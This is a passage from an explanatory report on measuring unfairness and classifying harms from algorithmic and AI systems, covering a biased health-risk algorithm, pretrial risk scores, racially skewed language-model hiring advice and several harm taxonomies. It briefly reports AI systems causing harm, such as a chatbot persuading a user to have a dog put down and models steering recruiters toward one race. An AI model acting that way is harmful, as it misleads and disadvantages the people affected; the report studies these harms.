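Formal definitions can also take context into account. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, adapt a principle from political philosophy that requires the evaluator to specify three things: the benefit or harm at stake, the traits that should make no difference to it, and the factors that may justify a difference. A system is fair if people who are alike in the justifying factors face the same distribution of benefit or harm, whatever their other traits. In the invented court, suppose that whether a defendant is harmless may justify a difference, but their group should not matter. The system passes if the harm is being flagged, since 20 harmless defendants are flagged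 in each group, but fails if the harm is detention, since 10 are detained in one group and 15 in the other. The formula is the same in both cases, and an evaluator has to know what the court does with a flag to choose the right harm.

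## How people and institutions turn model outputs into outcomes

If fairness depends on what an institution does with a model's output, researchers should be able to trace an output to the people who gain or lose from it and see how the setting changes the result. They have done this in hospitals, courts and hiring, where the losses are mostly allocative harms.

Shelby and colleagues divide allocative harm into two forms. *Opportunity loss* is unequal access to the information and resources people need to participate equally in society. It occurs when an advertiser uses race to decide who sees a housing advert, or when a ranking system puts men's CVs above everyone else's. *Economic loss* is direct financial damage. A shopper may see a higher price than others for the same product. A video platform's filter may cut creators' advertising income by penalising words with more than one meaning,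 which disproportionately affects queer and trans creators and creators of colour. The two forms often occur together. For example, a defendant who cannot pay bail may lose a job while in jail, and paying it leaves less money for rent.

To judge whether someone who was denied a resource suffered an allocative harm, an auditor needs a standard for who should have had priority. A clinic with 100 places and 101 patients must turn one away, however it chooses among them, so being turned away is not by itself an allocative harm.

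### The choice of target

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so they use software to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients for its programme if the software gave them a risk score above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

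The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs, the outcome the developer had chosen, would have found little wrong. The researchers also compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

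The cause was largely outside the software. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from seeing a doctor, for example if they have no transport or cannot leave work. The researchers also point to distrust of the health system and to the way doctors perceive Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore made patients with poorer access to care look healthier than they were.

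The size of the effect depends on how one corrects for it. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a working tool would have to predict. When the researchers trained new models on three different targets, again without race, the differences were smaller:

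| What the model predicts | Black share of highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so the choice of target depends partly on whether the programme is meant to treat sick people or to save money.

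The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. These figures describe who would be selected for the programmes, but do not show how many patients became sicker because they were not given a place. They also do not show that the sickest patients benefit most from a place, an assumption on which the programmes are based.

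Finding the fault required knowing something about how Americans get medical care, so the diagnosis supports the sociotechnical scholars' approach. The remedy was more conventional, since the developer could remove most of the measured bias by changing what the model predicts, without waiting for equal access to care.

The hospital's doctors also had a chance to correct the bias, because they saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3 percent would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health, 29.2 percent would have been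 Black. Enrolment also depended on eligibility rules, not only on the doctors' decisions.

### The judge who receives the score

Judges in Kentucky departed from their tool much more often. In 2011 the state made risk assessment mandatory in all pretrial release decisions, and the law professor Megan Stevenson later studied the effects. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) summarises her findings: the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90 percent of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to 35 percent before falling back. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail initially rose by 13 percentage points, and by more for defendants rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

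A forecast based on the recommendations alone would have put the release rate at more than twice its actual peak. This is an example of the framing trap, which here hid the reform's disappointing results rather than a racial disparity. Green and Chen report that Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities. That finding is consistent with white defendants' larger overall gain if they gained more because of where they lived, not because of how any one judge treated them.

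The study covers one state, and other changes in Kentucky's courts during those years could have contributed to the rise or the decline. Release without bail is also only one way out of jail, because some defendants pay bail. Virginia is another example. *Judging Risk* found that judges there varied widely in how they used the state's risk assessment instrument for sentencing, which had a reputation as a national model. Judges surveyed for the article were divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

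Court records can show that judges depart from risk scores, but they make it hard to tell whether the same score would have had a different effect on a different defendant. Green and Chen tested this in an experiment. They built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 released defendants, with about the same accuracy as tools in use. They recruited 554 laypeople online, each of whom read 25 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. A control group of 250 saw only the profiles, which included race. The other 304 also saw the tool's score.

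Seeing the scores lowered the false positive rate from 17.7 percent in the control group to 14.8 percent, with 50 percent as the threshold for a flag. Relative to what was possible, the improvement was about the same for Black and white defendants. But the tool alone would have had a rate of 10.1 percent. People who saw its scores also still had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants (18.3 percent) than for white defendants (9.0 percent).

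To measure how far a score moved people, Green and Chen used this formula:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here *c* is the control group's average estimate for a defendant, *t* is the average estimate among people who saw the score, and *r* is the score. If the control group estimates 30 percent, the score is 50 percent, and people who see the score estimate 40 percent, the influence is 10/20, or 0.5. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

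When the score was lower than the control group's estimate, it influenced predictions about Black and white defendants almost equally. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also predicted a risk above the score for Black defendants 30.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for white defendants. Race itself was not significantly associated with these departures. Participants were reacting to prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. Because the tool had already accounted for those records, participants counted them twice.

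These percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. The difference, about one point, was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged over defendants, although it was when they analysed each prediction separately. The participants were not judges, and their estimates did not affect whether anyone was jailed. The experiment does show that a score can pass a standard fairness test, in this case calibration, and still raise people's estimates more for one group than for another.

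The participants did not know when to disregard the risk tool, though defenders of such tools often argue that judges will. Their opinions of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

Better predictions could still affect judges' values. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that risk scores may make officials focus more on risk at the expense of other aims.

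### Advice from language models in hiring

Employers have since begun to use language models to screen CVs, usually with a person making the final choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether that person makes a difference. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online panel and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions for 16 occupations from the 528 who provided usable data.

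In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. The researchers had matched four of the candidates for quality. Two of these were white, and two were of one other race (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group). The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which someone chose him. Participants made their first choices without advice and then received three kinds of simulated AI recommendations in random order. Neutral advice favoured neither race. Moderately biased advice favoured either the white candidates or the other pair, as often as three real language models had favoured white candidates in the researchers' own tests. Severely biased advice recommended candidates of one race only.

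These are the results for the eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

| AI advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often people chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
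| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Human review had no detectable effect on moderate bias and only slightly reduced severe bias. Each participant chose three of four qualified candidates, two white and two non-white, so choosing "more white candidates" meant choosing two white and one non-white. When 90 percent of participants did so, a qualified white candidate had about a 95 percent chance of an interview and a qualified non-white candidate about 55 percent. Without advice, each had about a 75 percent chance. The advice therefore caused an opportunity loss for non-white candidates, even though a person approved every decision.

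The experiment may exaggerate how readily recruiters would follow the software's recommendations. When four candidates are equally good, following a recommendation is an easy way to choose between them. A recruiter might resist if the software preferred a weak candidate to a strong one. The experiment also used simulated recommendations and CVs written by AI. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that researchers can almost never get real hiring data.

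The baseline may also be unrealistic. Participants without advice treated the races about equally, but in a well-known 2004 field experiment cited by Wilson and colleagues, CVs with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. If recruiters are already biased, software could worsen or offset that bias, depending on which group it favors.

Distrusting the software only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who considered its advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percent on average when severely biased advice matched familiar stereotypes, such as by favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, but by 49.3 percent when it went against stereotype. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias and missed the other kind. That would fit a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, also cited by Wilson and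 colleagues, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link social groups with ideas such as high status, before screening any CVs. These participants tended to make less stereotypical choices, with shifts of about 13 percent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' test scores did not predict their decisions. For employers who already use such tests in bias training, these results are a reason for further trials.

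### When does human review help?

Laws and guidelines often require a "human in the loop", a person who can review or change an AI system's recommendation. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and colleagues, who ran the CV experiment, argue that such requirements are not enough, and mention similar findings on medical diagnosis and the perception of emotion. Their experiment is good evidence that adding a reviewer is not enough, but it did not test trained recruiters who have an hour to decide and must give written reasons. The researchers do not want to remove people from these decisions, and they acknowledge that earlier studies disagree on whether people reduce or amplify an AI system's bias.

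Some of the disagreement can be resolved by asking whether the person or the tool was more biased to begin with. A reviewer who copies every recommendation passes on the good ones as well as the bad. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which a simple language model screened CVs and reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. More human discretion might have made the invitations less fair, because a recruiter who overruled the model out of habit could have brought the gap back. The result does not show who got the jobs.

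Whether a reviewer can correct an error also depends on its type. A reviewer who knows that a defendant missed a hearing because of a hospital stay can correct that defendant's score. Biases between groups are harder to catch because they may be invisible in any single case. The hospital's doctors had access to patients' records, yet they left the racial mix of the programme almost unchanged. A doctor who considers one patient at a time cannot see that, across thousands of patients, Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score. The institution has to compare the groups to find such a bias.

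### Capacity, incentives and appeals

An institution's capacity limits what any correction can achieve. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which revisits the hospital case, notes that such care programmes have a limited number of places. In the data that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, enrolled patients made up 1.3 percent of the sample. A better prediction target would give those places to sicker people, but it would not create more places. An audit comparing groups would record a clear improvement even though most people who needed help still did not receive it.

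Companies can have an incentive to keep using a poor prediction target. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health algorithms, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 12.1 percent of costs in its highest-risk group, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model. A company that switched to predicting illness could therefore have scored worse on the industry's own test. Kentucky's judges may have had a different incentive, because judges can expect criticism if someone they release without bail commits a crime, while needless detentions seldom make the news. This could help explain why they returned to their old habits, but the release figures cannot confirm it. In an opinion piece for The Hill, Stevenson argues that the public should be able to see how judges use risk scores and with what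 results, particularly where judges face election.

Stevenson also calls for proper hearings, with a defence lawyer present and time to examine the evidence. In many parts of the United States, people lose their liberty after a one-minute hearing, which leaves little chance to point out that a conviction on the record belongs to somebody else. Criminal justice also has few detailed rules on how officials should use risk assessments, according to *Judging Risk*. In the experiments on defendants and CVs, the people being assessed had no chance to respond, so the results cannot show how many errors an appeal would correct.

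Appeals are better suited to correcting mistakes about individuals than to fixing a badly chosen prediction target. A defendant can prove that a record is wrong, but a Black patient who challenged a low score at the hospital might have found every figure behind it correct, because the patient's medical bills really were low.

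## How harms are sorted into categories

The patients, defendants and job applicants in these cases all risked losing something that an institution distributes. In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a paper that called such losses allocative harms and contrasted them with representational harms, which come from how a system portrays people. Shelby and colleagues credit the four with bringing allocative harm into discussions of machine learning, and say the two terms have been dominant in that field since.

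Researchers had documented representational harms before they had a name for them. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney reported that adverts shown with online searches for first names common among Black Americans were more likely to contain the word "arrest" than those shown with searches for names common among white Americans. If an employer rejected an applicant after seeing such an advert, the applicant would suffer an allocative harm. But the advert is demeaning even if no one is denied a job because of it, so it helps to have a separate term for that harm.

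The categories of allocative and representational harm do not cover every failure. A voice assistant that mishears one accent, for example, may neither withhold a resource nor portray anyone badly. In a 2020 Microsoft report on Fairlearn, a software toolkit for assessing fairness, Sarah Bird and colleagues called this kind of failure a quality-of-service harm.

### From 172 sources to five types

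By 2022 researchers were describing similar harms in different words, and most papers covered only one or two kinds. Shelby and her co-authors, most of whom worked at Google, tried to unite this work in a scoping review, a survey that maps what a field has written about a topic. They searched a large index of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm" and found 85 articles after removing duplicates. They added 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of professional bodies and campaign groups. After excluding 38 sources that were off topic or unavailable in full, they had 172.

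Two researchers read each source, recorded every harm it described, and gave each new kind of harm a label, or code. About 80 percent of the articles described more than one kind. The team then clustered the codes. For instance, they merged "physical harm" with "physical injury" and grouped online stalking with the sharing of explicit images without consent. They named each cluster after its dominant term if it had one. They repeated the process three times, aiming for a short list that a practitioner who knew little about harms could use.

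Shelby and colleagues also used established terms in their list. They kept the names allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm, and took the subtypes of representational harm from an earlier taxonomy of image tagging by Jared Katzman and colleagues. This spares readers a new vocabulary but also preserves earlier choices. For example, the list keeps one of Katzman's subtypes, "alienating social groups", although Shelby and colleagues found no other work in their collection that described it. The search phrases also included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so the review was almost certain to find those categories and is weak evidence that harms naturally divide this way.

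The codes were spread very unevenly across the five types of harm. The three anchored types began with 14, 11 and 10 codes. The other two, interpersonal and social system harm, took shape during the sorting and received 66 and 68. These figures count different descriptions of harm, not how often harm occurs, but they suggest that the two newer categories are broad and cover matters for which researchers had not agreed on terms.

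The finished taxonomy has five types and twenty subtypes. The examples come from the sources in the review.

| Type | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
| | Demeaning | Adverts suggest an arrest record beside Black-sounding names |
| | Erasing | A search for "lesbian wedding" shows straight weddings |
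| | Alienating | Image results give a user the sense of not belonging |
| | Denying self-identification | An app recognises only two genders and gets a user's wrong |
| | Reifying social categories | Software infers gender by comparing a face with a template |
| Allocative | Opportunity loss | A system wrongly denies people of colour mortgages |
| | Economic loss | A language model profits from artists' ideas and undercuts them |
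| Quality-of-service | Alienation | A speaker feels excluded by having to change accent for a device |
| | Increased labour | A speaker rephrases commands until the device responds |
| | Service or benefit loss | A dictated message says the opposite of what the speaker meant |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control | A photo app shows someone their dead mother during work |
| | Technology-facilitated violence | A man uses an app to interfere with his former partner's car |
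| | Diminished health and well-being | Maternity adverts follow a user who has miscarried |
| | Privacy violation | A shop's software infers a pregnancy before the family knows |
| Social system | Information | Users cannot tell how algorithms select what they see |
| | Cultural | A search for "thug" shows mostly Black men |
| | Political and civic | Bots fake a consensus and sway votes |
| | Socio-economic | The AI supply chain exploits workers |
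| | Environmental | Data centres use large amounts of water and fuel |

The categories overlap. Searches for "thug" and "unprofessional hairstyles" produce similar results, but the first is listed under cultural harm and the second under stereotyping. The difference is one of scale, since a participant in the "thug" study was talking about damage to the whole Black community. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge grey areas and advise users to consider several types of harm for each case instead of looking for a single correct one.

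### Dignity, performance and downstream effects

The plainer terms in this report's title match these categories only roughly. "Dignity violations" corresponds mainly to representational harm, and "downstream social effects" mainly to social system harm. "Performance disparities" are mainly the evidence for quality-of-service harm. Allocative and interpersonal harm have no plain term of their own.

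Alienation falls under two types of harm. It is a representational harm when an image tagger ignores how people's social group matters to what a picture shows, especially if the group has suffered an injustice. It is a quality-of-service harm when someone feels frustrated or estranged while using a product that fails them. A Black user of a voice assistant might experience both at once, so an auditor counting each type separately could count that user twice.

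Dignity is even harder to confine to one category. Shelby and colleagues mention dignity loss among the emotional harms under "diminished health and well-being", a subtype of interpersonal harm, and note that technology-facilitated violence often infringes dignity too. An audit that looked for dignity violations only in how a system portrays social groups would therefore miss a faked sexual image of a particular woman, which is among the most degrading things a system can produce.

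### Two taxonomies built from incidents

A review of research covers only harms that researchers have chosen to write about. Two other taxonomies draw on records of things that went wrong. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, developed the first with data from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) counts a case as AI harm only if it has four elements: a harm, an entity that suffers it, an AI system, and a link between the system's behaviour and the harm. A hiring tool that discriminates by picking candidates by name is at fault even if it is not the only cause, but a phone's assistant is not at fault if a child accidentally calls an expensive number. The framework separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible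 ones, such as invasion of privacy or unequal treatment. Like the OECD, it also separates actual harm from harm that was only possible. CSET used the framework to classify more than 200 incidents, according to its report *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* extends this scheme to the whole database. Ten of its thirteen categories are based on CSET's, and the other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and the sexual exploitation and abuse of children. A language model rates the severity of each incident in each category on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes an early CSET list that included harms to psychology, and Hoffmann and Frase name psychological harm as an intangible harm, but it was missing from the ten categories that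 MIT took over. A distressing chatbot conversation could therefore be counted as a harm under one version of the categories and left out under another.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents the second taxonomy, which volunteers developed so that journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens could understand it. More than 25 people, including lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists, worked from a repository of over 1,500 incidents and issues. They drafted definitions, applied them separately to the same incidents, and rewrote the ones that produced disagreement. The first nine rounds yielded more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm and 69 specific harms, such as "defamation" and "loss of right to due process". The group had not yet tested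 it on anyone outside the project, so they did not know whether the wider public would find it clear.

### One wrongful arrest under three schemes

Suppose facial recognition software wrongly matches a Black man's face to footage of a thief. The police arrest him and hold him for five days. He loses a week's wages and is badly shaken. The software also makes more errors on darker skin. This case is invented, but Hoffmann and Frase, as well as Abercrombie and colleagues, cite wrongful arrests among the documented harms of AI.

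| Taxonomy | Possible labels | What else a coder records |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Political and civic harm; economic loss; diminished well-being | No fixed list |
| CSET, as extended by MIT | Financial loss (tangible); violation of rights, unequal treatment and psychological harm (intangible) | Who was harmed, by which system, through what link, and how severely |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Loss of right to liberty and security; discrimination; loss of earnings; trauma | Whether each harm is actual or potential |

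The review-based taxonomy draws attention to the social pattern behind the arrest, but the arrest is somewhat hard to classify under it. Shelby and colleagues list wrongful arrest as a political and civic harm, though they also mention it as a possible consequence of denying people the chance to identify themselves, which is a representational harm. The software's higher error rate on darker skin suggests a quality-of-service harm as well, but that category usually describes the experience of the person using the product. Here the user was a police officer, for whom the software may have seemed to work well.

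Under CSET's scheme, if the officers had been warned that a match was not proof and arrested the man anyway, a coder would have to decide whether the software's behaviour still contributed enough to count. The scheme's severity rating would also let an analyst compare this arrest with a fatal car crash, which may or may not be helpful. Abercrombie's scheme would probably be the most useful to the man's lawyer, since it names the right he lost. It also separates actual harms from potential ones. The loss of his job would be an actual harm if news reports said it had happened, and a potential harm if they only suggested it might.

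Coding rules can hide as much as the categories do. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents using the OECD's harm types, has coders record the kind of subject "most directly harmed", such as an individual, a group or society. Under that rule, this arrest counts as harm to an individual, and a hundred similar arrests, entered one at a time, could appear as a hundred harmed individuals and no harmed group.

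### Applying the categories to disability

In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) applied the five types of harm to research about disabled people. They screened 423 publications, kept 76, and found 175 instances of harm, which they grouped into 48 patterns. In one instance, a wheelchair user's computer would unlock for the user's cat but not for the user, who had to get down on the floor before the camera would work. They found nineteen of the twenty subtypes, all except environmental harm.

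Three patterns were new. One is the inability to check a system's output. For example, a blind person who relies on software to describe a photograph may be unable to tell when the description is wrong. Another is rushed or forced adoption, such as when an organisation replaces human interpreters with cheap sign language software that meets a legal requirement but not deaf people's needs. The third is the reinforcement of the "medical model", which treats disability as a defect to fix and ignores how people's surroundings contribute to it.

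The taxonomy worked well for identifying harms but less well for sorting them. Wang and colleagues introduce the inability to check output as a quality-of-service harm, but in their results they put it under interpersonal harms, where they discuss users' dependence on the software. Either category is reasonable. They also merged "increased labour" with "service or benefit loss" because, for disabled users, the two differed mainly in severity. The first author did the annotation and synthesis. The team chose not to seek agreement on every label because they considered differences of interpretation informative, so another team could reasonably arrive at a number other than 48.

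The counts are also a poor guide to how common each harm is in the real world, as the researchers caution. Interpersonal harms made up 61 of the 175 instances and allocative harms about a tenth. But the researchers had chosen publications that focus on users' experiences, and someone rejected by a hiring algorithm may never learn that it existed.

### People who belong to more than one group

Taxonomies of harm usually don't specify who suffers it, and analysts often consider one identity at a time. This can miss *intersectional* harms, which arise from a combination of identities. Suppose a platform has 1,000 each of girls, boys, women and men, and 12 girls, 2 boys, 4 women and 2 men become targets of faked sexual images. Dividing users by sex gives a rate of 8 per 1,000 among girls and women together, and dividing them by age gives 7 per 1,000 among children, but neither shows that the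 rate among girls is 12 per 1,000.

Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, examined combinations of identities in 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model following a set rubric identified 1,513 harmed subjects and their identities, with a reported accuracy of 98 percent. Harm was up to three times greater for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour, and upper-class political elites.

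The same study found that age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender. By contrast, the earlier *AI for All* (2024) linked 189 of 551 incidents in the database to diversity and inclusion, with race the most frequent attribute and gender second, at 60 incidents. The results may differ partly because fake videos of politicians have become common and partly because the coders were looking for different things.

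The finding about political elites needs particular care because journalists write about politicians far more than about most people, so a faked video of a minister is more likely to be reported than one of a shop assistant. Harm to lower-class people of colour is probably underreported, so their true share could be higher than the reports imply. Experiments on models don't depend on press coverage. *ABLEIST* (2025) tested language models on hiring scenarios involving disabled candidates and found that certain harms, including tokenism and portrayals of disabled people as superhuman, increased significantly when the candidates had further marginalised identities. This supports the general claim that harms compound, but not the threefold figure.

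### What incident databases leave out

All incident studies depend on someone noticing a harm, linking it to AI and making it public. The AI Incident Database (2026), which consists mostly of news articles, describes its records as "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality". One of its editors has been searching south-eastern European news for cases that the mainly English-language collection had missed.

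This method rarely captures some harms. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from two repositories using a list based partly on Abercrombie's. Impersonation and identity theft appeared 108 times, while job loss and excessive energy consumption appeared once each. Both repositories define an incident as an event, and a slow decline in demand for illustrators is not a single event. The coders also assigned at most two harms to each incident and assumed the worst plausible outcome when the facts were unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the decision as a mistake without knowing whether it was one.

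The same pattern appears in the larger collection. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a June 2026 export of MIT's tracker with 1,498 incidents. Of these, 567 involved malicious actors and only 24 involved socio-economic and environmental harms, such as effects on jobs and the climate. These counts do not measure how much damage each domain causes, and MIT warns that its scale does not capture harms that build up across many events.

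Reporting bias has other sources too. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational subjects such as deepfakes are over-reported, and that companies have little reason to disclose problems they find during development. Students and employees who use AI against the rules try to hide it. Counting incidents is also difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the OECD's monitor groups news stories within a four-day window, so an incident that stays in the news for longer can become several entries.

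Better records could remove some of these distortions. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, recommends linking repeated incidents over time and recording whether each report came from a journalist, a regulator, a platform or a school. For now, a database can prove that a kind of harm occurs but not that it is rare. A long run of similar cases is a good reason to investigate.

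### The case against making lists

Berman, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* that the effects of a generative AI system, one that produces text, images or sound, depend on where people use it. A general list of harms will therefore always be incomplete. They add that developers keep making separate taxonomies for language models, image generators and speech generators, which puts the technology at the centre and makes its developers the natural people to assess it. A taxonomy could instead be organised around a setting, such as schools or courts. Listing a harm also gives it importance, and once evaluation becomes standard practice, concerns missing from the list are easier to ignore.

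Berman and colleagues' other main objection is that some effects are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Speech and language tools often work badly in Indigenous languages, and a developer can make these tools more accurate by collecting more recordings and texts. But some Māori and Australian Aboriginal communities care more about controlling their language data, and passing it on to their own descendants, than about having better software. The gain in accuracy and the loss of control can't be measured in the same units, and Berman and colleagues deny that developers are in a good position to weigh one against the other.

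These objections apply more to some taxonomies than to others. A five-level severity scale that covers injury, privacy and false beliefs encourages the kind of comparison that the critics distrust. A list of types encourages this less, and Shelby and colleagues warn against using theirs on its own to calculate how much harm a system does. They also anticipate the objection that their list is incomplete. Their sources were mostly in English and Western in outlook, and they admit that a structured list can limit its users' imagination.

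The argument for using a list of harms is that, without one, people will probably consider only the harms they happen to think of. There is evidence that specialists overlook a good deal. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared 2,182 papers on AI safety with 4,226 on AI ethics. Only 11.3 percent of the safety papers had even one sentence mentioning harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of the ethics papers. Safety researchers tended to name what the model did, using words such as "jailbreak" and "outputs", while ethics researchers tended to name who was affected. None of 91 safety papers on evaluating harms and trustworthiness treated race as a substantial topic, although that field's definition includes biased and unfair outputs.

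That shows a need for prompting, but not that a taxonomy provides it. A direct test would compare the harms that similar teams identify with and without a list. None of these studies did that, though the disability review comes closest. It found cases under nearly every heading in the list it used, and also three patterns that the list lacked, so in this case the categories did not prevent new ideas.

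Berman and colleagues concede that taxonomies help practitioners identify a broad range of effects and the people who have a stake in them. Their priority, however, is a lasting arrangement in which those people take part in decisions and can hold developers to account. For Indigenous languages, a developer working through the five types of harm could identify both the poor performance (a quality-of-service harm) and the loss of cultural property (a cultural harm), but it would still be up to the community whether to collect the recordings.

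## Dignity violations

More accurate software would not resolve the complaint of a community that wants control over recordings of its language, and individuals can have similar complaints. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, describe a loan applicant whom an algorithm labels a credit risk but still rates suitable for a loan. The applicant gets the loan, but the system has done some harm if the label is wrong and the applicant comes to believe it.

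An output or procedure can violate dignity even when nobody loses money or access to a service. It may demean a group, deny people a say in how others define them, or decide something important about a person without anyone considering the individual case. An auditor needs to know which of these is at issue because each requires different evidence.

### Standing, self-definition and individual attention

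Deborah Hellman argues that distinguishing between people is wrongful discrimination when it demeans some of them, that is, treats them as having less moral worth than others. If a school seats pupils by surname, with A to M on the left of the hall and N to Z on the right, nobody has reason to object. If it seats Black pupils on the left and white pupils on the right, the seats are just as good, but the arrangement repeats a practice that ranked people by race. Hellman thinks this can be demeaning even if the head teacher means no insult and some pupils feel none, because the meaning of an act depends on its history and on the power of the person performing it.

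People can also object to a description that doesn't rank them below anyone. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, draws on German constitutional law, where courts have worked out the idea of dignity in unusual detail and developed it into a right of personality, which gives people some control over the picture others form of them. In 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this right includes "substantial influence in deciding what information is attributed to their person". Suppose an advertising system infers from a man's browsing that he is gay and categorizes him that way. Even if the guess is right and the advertiser thinks no less of gay men, the man has lost the choice of whether to present himself as gay.

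German courts also use an "object formula", under which the state violates human dignity if it treats a person as a mere object. Orwat raises a related concern about statistical sorting, which applies facts about a group to individuals without examining them. For example, an airline could save money by grounding every pilot above a certain age instead of checking whether each one is still fit to fly. Machine learning sorts people this way using many more characteristics, and often with data from groups that do not include the person concerned.

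Every rule generalises, and human attention can be of little value. A judge who spends one minute on a bail hearing hardly considers the individual, and a borrower who gets an instant loan may prefer a decision made without human review. The objection that automated decisions disregard the individual is strongest where people depend heavily on the decision, as with welfare or asylum. The legal scholar Höfling, whom Orwat cites, suggests asking whether compensating mechanisms still protect the person's status as a subject. In a benefits system, an auditor could check whether claimants can explain their circumstances to an official with the time and authority to change the result, which testing the software's outputs would not show.

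### Six kinds of representational harm

Tests of outputs are better suited to finding insults to a group's standing and interference with self-definition. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks for both in image taggers, programs that attach descriptive words to photographs. These tags can affect what readers notice and how they think of a group, so the paper treats a representational harm as affecting every member of the group, including those who were never in a photograph.

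*Stereotyping* applies an over-general belief about a group. Some image taggers systematically labelled female doctors "nurse", and others mistook women on snowboards for men. Accurate tags can stereotype too. Some taggers tended to describe men by their professions and women by their appearance, and checking each tag against its photograph might reveal no mistake.

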